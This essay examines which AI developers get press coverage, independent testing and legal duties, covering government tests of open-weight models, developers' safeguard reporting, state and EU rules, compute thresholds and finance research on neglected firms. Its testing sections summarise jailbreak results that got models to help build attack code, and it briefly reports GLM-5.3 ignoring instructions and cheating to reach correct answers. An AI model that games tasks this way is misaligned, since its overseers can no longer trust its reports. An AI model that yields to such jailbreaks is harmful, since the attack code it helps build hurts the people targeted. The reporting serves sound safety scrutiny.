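Attention to Character.AI, a startup whose chatbots play characters, came too late. A 14-year-old boy in Florida who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots killed himself in February 2024, and the case became widely known in October, when his mother sued the company. Attention to image tools has also come after the harm. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nude images. By then, the sites had drawn about 200 million visits in six months, and many women and girls had become victims.

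These cases are evidence against the idea that small companies go unnoticed, but a list like this can only include cases that someone looked into. Encouragingly, the early scrutiny of Replika and Snap required only an ordinary account and someone willing to pretend to be a child. Doing the same for dozens of other companion apps would take little effort.

### What finance research finds about the press

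Economists mostly find that press coverage matters for listed companies. In *Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns*, Fang and Peress (2009) counted articles published in four large US newspapers between 1993 and 2002 about every company on the New York Stock Exchange and 500 random ones from Nasdaq. Each month they compared stocks that had no coverage with those that had heavy coverage. The stocks with no coverage later returned about 3% a year more, after adjusting for standard measures of risk. The gap was between 8% and 12% among small stocks and those that few analysts followed.

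A higher return benefits investors, but it means the company has to sell its shares for less to raise money. One explanation is that investors want compensation for holding stock in little-known companies. The study can't rule out that newspapers ignore companies for reasons that also affect their returns. Obscurity may not hurt AI developers in the same way, since people who download a free model don't demand compensation when no journalist has investigated it.

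*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) is more relevant to who finds AI incidents. It traced who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the securities regulator, which is responsible for policing such fraud, for only 7%. OpenAI's recent history looks rather similar, in that a victim, a group of independent researchers and the company's own staff each uncovered part of it.

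Dyck and colleagues also found that journalists gain reputation from exposing a fraud mainly when the case is large. If that holds for AI, reporters have more reason to investigate OpenAI than a small developer. The study covers only companies with more than $750 million in assets, partly because frauds at smaller ones are less likely to come out, so it has no data on who exposes those.

The best evidence that the press changes companies' behaviour comes from areas where a local newspaper closed. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) compared facilities of listed US companies before and after a closure, using facilities elsewhere as a control group. After a closure, violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and the penalties for them by 15.2%, so the severity of violations seems to have risen more than their number. The true effect could be larger, because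 regulators also lost a source of tips and may have missed more violations.

A local paper covers a chemical plant because it is nearby, even if the owner is obscure. AI reporting has no obvious equivalent, and most small developers never had regular coverage to lose, so the 15.2% figure can't be applied to them. It does suggest that companies behave differently when they expect someone to write about them.

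## Who tests open-weight models, and what do the tests leave out?

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer, so these models ought to be the easiest to scrutinise. Outsiders test some of them a lot, including Alibaba's. But very few testers check what a model does after someone has modified it, though modification is the main extra danger of releasing weights. The largest public series of government tests covers three developers, all Chinese, and deals mostly with hacking.

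### Why a test of the download isn't enough

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, ban customers who misuse it and fix flaws as they come up. A tester with an ordinary account sees roughly what other customers see. With open weights, the tester and the user may be running quite different systems. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, particularly on safeguards.

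Because users who run their own copy of GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards, CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI didn't test a copy with the refusals removed, so the assessment doesn't show how much more dangerous such a copy would be.

Safeguards can also disappear by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes, and standard tests often missed the problem. If a company downloads GLM-5.2 and retrains it on its own customer-service records, CAISI's results may no longer hold for that version, and the company might not know.

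People can also keep using copies of an open-weight model long after it was tested. Casper and colleagues note that extra training and longer reasoning have raised some models' abilities well above what their developers advertised. A model that seemed harmless in 2025 could become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it, and the developer can't withdraw it. Thorough testing would require retesting old models from time to time, which few people have much reason to do.

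Running an existing test on an unmodified model can be very cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. Most of the cost probably comes from building good tests and trying enough modifications to be confident about the worst case. Casper and colleagues report that a model can resist one kind of tampering and fail against another, and that trying every variation would take too much computing power. There is no agreed standard procedure either. Some major open-weight developers also put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing, so researchers who can download a model may not be free to test it.

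### What the government tests cover

CAISI has published at least six assessments of models that were open-weight or about to become so. Most appear in a list kept by NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to. The first, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, came out in September 2025. CAISI then reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) in May 2026. The GLM-5.2 assessment followed in July, along with a joint assessment with UK AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The latest, from September, covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers about their own tests of the model, summarises CAISI's assessment.

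| Published | Tester | Model | Subjects | Main safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, security, censorship | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, downloads | No misuse tests reported; heavy censorship in Chinese |
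| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | No safeguard tests reported |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hacking and biology safeguards, agent security | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to develop attack code as an agent |
| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Hacking only (preliminary) | Safeguards did not stop it attempting offensive hacking tasks |
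| September 2026 | CAISI, as summarised by Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the broadest of those from 2026. It covered hacking, agent security and safeguards, on which Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing attack code step by step, so a tester who tried only the openly malicious requests would have thought the model fairly well protected. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it was handling emails, calendars and documents.

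Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service, on 16 July 2026, and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have held the weights back. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attack code or carry out offensive operations. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, and completed all of them in one of ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The two institutes called the assessment preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run. They tested only hacking, so the results don't cover K3's safeguards on biology, for example.

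CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that outsiders can correct a developer's claims about capability as well as safety. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which used questions that DeepSeek couldn't have seen, put it level with a model released eight months earlier. CAISI did not report whether V4 Pro would refuse to help an attacker. UK AISI later tested the same model on hacking tasks and found that its safeguards barely interfered.

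### Which models the governments leave out

Both institutes seem to choose models mainly for their capability. UK AISI says it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as candidates for the open-weight model most capable at hacking. CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking even though few people were using it. A month after release, it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage. Choosing by capability is a sensible way to look for new hacking abilities, which will probably appear first in the strongest models, but a poor way to learn about the models that most people download.

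NIST's list includes no assessments of Alibaba, Mistral or Meta, even though Alibaba's Qwen models are widely downloaded. One Alibaba model appears in the Kimi K2 Thinking report, but only for comparison in the censorship test. OpenAI's gpt-oss likewise serves as a reference point for capability. The focus on China probably explains some of these gaps, since CAISI's reports track how far Chinese models trail American ones, and Mistral, a French developer, doesn't fit that comparison.

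Mistral and Meta didn't make up for this with their own reporting, at least in mid-2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type, with no further capability testing. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

The assessments also cover a narrow range of risks. Of the six from 2026, only the one for GLM-5.2 covers biology. None covers conversations about self-harm, emotional dependence or fake sexual images, although incident databases record such harms.

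Governments may know more than they publish. UK AISI tested open-weight models internally in 2025 but first publicly compared their hacking ability with that of closed models in its July 2026 analysis. It could also have internal results on models from Mistral or Alibaba. But customers can't use unpublished results to choose a model, and developers face less pressure to fix problems that stay private.

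### Four tests of the same model

GLM-5.3 has had far more attention than most open-weight models. At least four organisations published tests of it between 17 September and 30 October 2026, and all four looked at hacking. CAISI was first, and Anthropic followed on 29 September with the post by Fasano and colleagues, who used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

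Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that Z.ai's safeguards are weak. Claude also has the advantage of running on servers where Anthropic can keep its filters on. But the finding is plausible, because CAISI and UK AISI had already seen GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attempt offensive tasks. Other researchers can also check it themselves, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights for download. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities could also help people defend their systems.

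The security company Irregular published its tests of GLM-5.3 at the end of October. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) also covers. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

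Some of this repetition is valuable. Irregular found a problem with following instructions that a hacking score alone wouldn't reveal, and a result from several independent testers is more convincing than one from a competitor. GLM-5.3 was also an obvious choice, since it trailed the best closed models at hacking by only six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Even so, a fifth hacking test of GLM-5.3 would probably teach us less than a first serious test of a widely used model that nobody has examined. Z.ai had only $105 million in revenue in 2025, so its experience shows that testers will examine a smaller developer when its model is impressive enough.

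### What developers report about their own models

For their survey of developers' documents, Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and chose the most popular model family from each. They then looked for any mention of five kinds of safeguard:

- choosing training data for safety
- training the model to resist tampering
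- testing what happens when someone tampers with it
- releasing it in stages
- building in ways to trace copies

Six of the ten reports, all from large companies, mention choosing training data for safety: those from Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. IBM gave the subject a section, while Google and Alibaba gave it one to three sentences. DeepSeek, Z.ai, LG's research arm and GSAI-ML, the group behind the LLaDA model, mention none of the five safeguards.

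Only OpenAI reported tampering tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, it retrained the model towards harmful uses to find out how dangerous someone else could make it, and it published the results in a separate paper. None of the ten reports mentions the other three safeguards. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM could easily afford to test for tampering, so a lack of money doesn't explain why they reported no such tests.

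Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used safeguards it didn't report. They didn't judge whether the reported safeguards work, and they left out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish, because users can leave these off.

Developers' silence on training models to resist tampering may also have an innocent explanation. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have broken even the best methods with a modest amount of retraining, so developers may have had little worth reporting. This doesn't excuse their silence on tampering tests, since OpenAI has shown that a developer can run them before release.

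### Image models and modified copies

The survey also covered six image and video models that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. Only two of the reports, those for FLUX from Black Forest Labs and Wan from Alibaba, mention choosing training data for safety, each in three sentences or fewer. The reports for the other four models, two from Stability AI, one from Tencent and one from Lightricks, mention none of the five safeguards. Some of these models are older than the text models in the survey, which may partly explain why their developers wrote so little.

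None of the six government assessments covers a system that generates images, voices or video. This is a serious gap, given how many reported incidents involve such material. Stability AI, Black Forest Labs and Lightricks, which make such systems, are all far smaller than Google, so the people most worried that smaller developers are neglected have a good case here.

Modified copies are even harder to track. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Casper and colleagues say that sites like Hugging Face struggle to find models that break their rules. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which models it came from, but covering a whole site would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Current methods also have trouble when someone has merged several models or trained one on another's outputs.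 Hidden marks in a model's weights could help, but ordinary modifications can erase them.

Documentation doesn't fill this gap either, because model cards on Hugging Face often contain little information. If a modified model causes harm, investigators may therefore be unable to tell which model it came from or whether anyone tested it.

Most modified models probably don't need a full evaluation. Someone who adapts a small model to sort emails hasn't created a hacking threat. But the few dangerous models are mixed in with thousands of harmless ones, and the people who make them on purpose have good reason not to document what they did.

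### What open weights make possible

Open weights also allow safety research that isn't possible with closed models. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. UK AISI's model transparency team relies on access to weights for some of its work. Researchers who can only use a model through an account can't examine its internals, and they may lose access when the developer replaces it.

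Open-weight models are especially useful to academics who study attacks. Hall (2026) interviewed Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Foerster said that some companies give special access to people working on defence, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Hugging Face also used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, because commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

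Some open-weight developers have also become more careful since the Casper survey. Z.ai's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 mentions none of the five safeguards. But in August 2026, the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used the time to test and strengthen its controls. Selected partners got access first.

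The reporters Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anthropic's results from the following month suggest that this training had limited effect. The screening and monitoring can't protect against someone who runs the model privately without them.

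Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Users can't simply switch off this kind of safeguard. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some performance that customers might have paid for, so it seems to have taken the risk seriously. But the previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking.

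It isn't clear how far this approach can go. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which removing dangerous biology material greatly reduced what models knew about it, and they think removing a whole technical field works better than removing a narrow topic. Hacking is a harder case because people need much of the same knowledge to defend their systems. A model can also look up some of what it never learned. In one experiment, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper. An outside test of K3.1 Pro with search tools would show how much protection Moonshot gained, but NIST's list of CAISI's work did not include one by early December.

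## Which developers do safety laws and government testing schemes cover?

Most new safety laws concentrate on the same large companies that testers and reporters do, rather than making up for that uneven attention. California, New York and Illinois reserve their main duties for developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU sets a lower threshold for model size and ignores revenue, so its rules reach more developers. The US government also runs a voluntary testing scheme, which selects models by their hacking ability but most likely leaves out all open-weight models.

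### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets two thresholds (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations, also called FLOP). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same company count towards the total. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

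SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a report with each new model, but the report needs little more than a release date, the supported languages, the intended uses, any restrictions and some contact details. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they can't punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Their summaries have to state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

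SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that released a frontier model without the required report would violate the law but face no fine under it.

New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. She signed the final version in March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Large frontier developers will also have to register with the state's financial regulator and share the cost of running the scheme. Fines, which again apply only to large frontier developers, can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

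Illinois also uses these thresholds but adds an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. No other state requires such an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Other parts of SB 315, including registration, start in January 2027.

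An Illinois auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, but doesn't have to test any models. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass fairly easily, as long as the framework covers the required subjects. This is a weakness, since SaferAI scored even the best company's framework at only 34%.

Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not include audits.

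### What the state laws leave out

California excluded smaller developers on purpose. In its findings, the legislature mentions "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but concedes that models from such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

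The state laws also cover only extreme harms. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Fake nude images and emotional dependence on a companion app don't qualify, whatever the size of the company responsible. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have been reportable either, because nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

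Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's SB 243, which has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026, has no size threshold. It requires operators to have, among other things, a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. This seems a better way to reach small companion apps than lowering the thresholds in SB 53, since the apps' models may be far less advanced than frontier models.

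It is often hard to tell which developers are covered, because they rarely publish how much compute they use. Illinois will publish a list of registered large frontier developers, which will help a little. But a company missing from the list might be below the thresholds or might have failed to register.

### The EU and China

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act lets the European Commission fine these developers from August 2026.

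The basic duties are to document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models, whatever their size or revenue, have to evaluate and red-team them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

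Developers of open-source models don't need to provide the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. They lose the exemption if their model has systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk, and can consider the number of users, among other factors. It could therefore designate a widely used model that took little compute to train, though it doesn't have to.

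The Act itself doesn't require outside testing. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Code's requirement that signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Code allows exceptions, for example when a developer searches for a suitable evaluator and finds none. It offers small and medium-sized companies help and simpler ways to comply, but doesn't exempt them. Developers can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show that they comply with the Act another way.

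China's rules depend mainly on whether the public can use a service. Measures from 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator for generative AI services that are offered to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion. The measures set no revenue or compute threshold, so small companies aren't exempt. But the required tests mostly cover illegal or politically sensitive content, and a model that passes them could still be very helpful to a hacker. The measures apply to services in China, so they offer little protection to someone abroad who downloads a model's weights.

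### The White House's voluntary scheme

The US government's scheme began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes it as a major departure from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Under the order, officials use classified tests to measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

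This threshold has an advantage over those in the state laws because it depends on what a model can do. A startup that trained a very capable hacking model on little compute would qualify. However, the tests are classified, so developers have to ask whether they qualify.

The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished in time for the deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose its contents, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported, and it still hadn't published them on 10 September, according to Watson and Rinaldi (2026), in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. What we know about its scope therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters, and their accounts differ:

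- In the Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported an exemption for open models made by US companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described it in the same way.
- Politico's reporters gave no nationality. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, wrote that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.
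- Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) was broader still, as the headline suggests.

These accounts are mostly consistent. Ramkumar also reported that the government would ask only for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. That would exclude Chinese open-weight models even without an exemption for open models. So the scheme most likely covers no open-weight models from any country.

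CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 the following month, so the Reuters headline can't be true of everything the government does. CAISI doesn't need the voluntary scheme to test a model that anyone can download. American open-weight models are also exempt from the scheme, but CAISI hasn't published an assessment of one.

The scheme is also likely to add to the attention the leading three already get. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part, but thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky if safety concerns came up later, so companies may feel pressure to take part even though the review is voluntary.

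Congress might replace both the scheme and the state laws. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The draft was still under negotiation then, so companies couldn't count on it to override the New York and Illinois laws.

### Three developers under the same rules

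The table shows which duties would apply in 2028, after the Illinois audits start, to three hypothetical developers that offer their models in the EU and all three states, if the rules don't change. The first is a very large company whose closed model is among the best at hacking. The second is a startup with a closed model, few customers and a lot of investors' money. The third is a lab that releases open weights.

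| | Closed giant | Well-funded startup | Open-weight lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| Training compute (operations) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Basic report with each model (states) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports (states) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety framework and risk summaries (states) | Yes | No | No |
| Annual audit (Illinois) | Yes | No | No |
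| Fines under the three state laws | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation and risk reduction (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review before release (White House) | Yes, if it agrees | Only if its model is among the best at hacking | No |

The startup used twice as much compute as the state threshold, so its model could be about as dangerous as the giant's. But it owes the states little more than a basic report and incident notices, and state law sets no fine for failing to provide them. Revenue is a poor guide to what a company like this can afford, because investors are paying for its training runs. If its revenue passed $500 million, it would count as large the following year, and Illinois law would give it 90 days to hire an auditor.

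The three states' laws place no obligations on the open-weight lab because it is below their compute threshold. Revenue matters only for developers above that threshold, so the lab would be exempt even if its revenue were $100 billion. Only the EU requires it to evaluate its model.

Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, looks similar to the open-weight lab because its 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the state threshold. Even if GLM-5.3 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, Z.ai would have only the same duties as the startup in 2026.

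### What a compute threshold misses

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of tokens it was trained on, and then by six. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimated compute used to train Qwen3's top model is about a twentieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and half of the EU's. The estimate leaves out later training, but that training would have needed about 20 times as much compute as the original run to reach the American threshold. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and many newer models are larger. Still, the top model in one of the world's most widely used families was apparently too small for the state laws to cover, although Alibaba's revenue is far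 above $500 million.

Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses more and more models that would once have counted as dangerous. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also cover many that are harmless by current standards.

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain some of that model's abilities. SB 53 counts the compute used for the developer's own training run and later modifications, but it doesn't mention the compute someone else spent on the stronger model. Someone who downloads a huge open-weight model and removes its safeguards is probably exempt too, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute that person used.

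Compute thresholds are practical partly because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but may not know what the model can do until much later. California has to consider in its annual review how easily companies can tell in advance whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. A capability test like the White House's makes both harder, particularly if the test is classified. Using both kinds of threshold would probably catch more of the dangerous models than either alone.

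### Why exempt small companies at all?

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an annual audit cost $2 million, including staff time, that would be 0.01% of the giant's revenue but 2% of the open-weight lab's. If the lab has only five safety researchers, preparing for the audit could also take them away from work that would make its models safer. Large companies might welcome a rule that hurts their smaller rivals.

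This is a good argument against requiring full audits of every developer, but a much weaker one against requiring basic disclosure. Writing down a model's intended uses and any safety tests takes very little work, and most developers already publish a model card. The state laws also distinguish light duties from heavy ones, but they impose both only above 10²⁶ operations.

### What happened when small companies avoided Sarbanes-Oxley

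The US has already tried something similar with financial reporting. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires listed companies to assess their internal controls (the checks that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts) and have an auditor confirm the assessment. Larger companies had to start in late 2004. The securities regulator let companies wait if their public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) was less than $75 million.

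This created a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor almost at random. Companies with a float just above $75 million had to comply, while very similar ones just below did not. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared the two groups. Some companies had kept their float down to avoid the rule, which would have distorted the comparison, so Iliev used float from 2002, before companies knew the threshold.

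Complying roughly doubled a small company's audit fees. It also made reported earnings more conservative, which suggests that managers had less room to overstate them. The market value of small companies that had to comply fell, so investors seem to have thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

These results support both sides of the AI debate. The requirement burdened small companies, but it also improved reporting, and exempt companies missed out on that improvement. The fall in market value is less relevant to AI. Shareholders both pay for an audit and gain from more honest accounts, whereas if a small developer releases a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people who don't own its shares. An audit could therefore be worthwhile for society even if it made the developer less valuable.

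Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied companies below the size threshold and found signs that some stayed small to keep an exemption that was meant to help them. They invested less than comparable companies and paid out more cash to shareholders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which help keep a share price down.

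The regulator repeatedly postponed the deadline, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below $75 million from the auditor's part of Section 404. California's annual review makes the AI exemptions easier to revisit, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

AI developers probably won't limit their revenue to stay below $500 million. Growth is worth far more to them than the cost of an audit, and many are growing so quickly that they would soon pass the threshold anyway. Training compute is easier to adjust. A company with $1 billion in revenue that planned a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by 5%, lose very little capability and avoid all three state laws. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice unless the company published its compute figures.

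## What happens to listed companies when analysts stop covering them?

Congress exempted small companies from part of Sarbanes-Oxley, and stock analysts neglect them by choice. Economists have found that when a company loses one of its analysts, its share price falls slightly, it invests less, and its managers seem to behave somewhat worse, sometimes at the expense of people who don't own its shares. Some companies make up for the loss by disclosing more. Most of the evidence comes from companies that lost one analyst and kept several others, so it is a less reliable guide to companies that have none.

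### Why analysts prefer large companies

The analysts in these studies work for brokers, which buy and sell shares on behalf of investors. The analysts publish forecasts, recommend which shares to buy or sell, and question managers on conference calls. *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models* (Kelly and Ljungqvist, 2009) explains that brokers recover the cost of this research through account fees and trading commissions, or subsidise it from other parts of the business such as investment banking, rather than charging investors for each report.

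*Diversity In Analyst Coverage* (Branson and Pagach, 2006) describes the economist Ravi Bhushan's 1989 argument for why large companies get more coverage. Investors who learn something about a company before everyone else can profit only by trading on it. Other people are less likely to notice those trades if the company is large, because its shares trade heavily. Information about large companies is therefore worth more to investors, so more analysts supply it. Bhushan also found that more analysts cover companies with a high proportion of institutional shareholders, such as pension funds.

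Branson and Pagach found that even within one industry, American oil refining, the number of analysts per company ranged from one to 76 in the late 1980s. The gap in attention is probably even larger than the gap in analyst numbers. Harford, Jiang and colleagues (2016) found that analysts put more effort into the companies that matter most for their careers. Among the companies an analyst covered, the larger and more heavily traded ones got more accurate and more frequent forecasts.

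### Merton's model of little-known companies

Merton (1987), in *A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information*, explains why being little known might be expensive for a company. He assumes that investors buy only shares they know about. If few investors know a company, those few have to hold all its shares, so each has a lot of money invested in one company. They will do this only if they expect a higher return, which means a lower share price and a higher cost of capital (the return investors demand before they will fund the company).

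Merton calls the extra return the "shadow cost" of incomplete information and writes it as λ:

λ = δ × σ² × x × (1 − q) / q

Here q is the fraction of investors who know the company, and x is the company's share of the whole stock market's value. The term σ² measures how much the company's returns vary for reasons of its own, and δ measures how much investors dislike risk. (The exact increase in the expected return is λ times a factor slightly above one.)

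If every investor knows the company, q is 1 and the extra return is zero. If half of them know it, (1 − q) / q is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. If a tenth know it, it is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. So when the share of investors who know the company falls to a fifth of its size, from half to a tenth, the extra return becomes nine times as large.

Whether that is a lot of money depends on the other terms. Merton suggests 2 for δ and 0.08 for σ² as typical values. For a company that makes up 1% of the market, the extra annual return would be:

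- with q = 0.5: 2 × 0.08 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points
- with q = 0.1: 2 × 0.08 × 0.01 × 9 = 0.0144, or 1.44 percentage points

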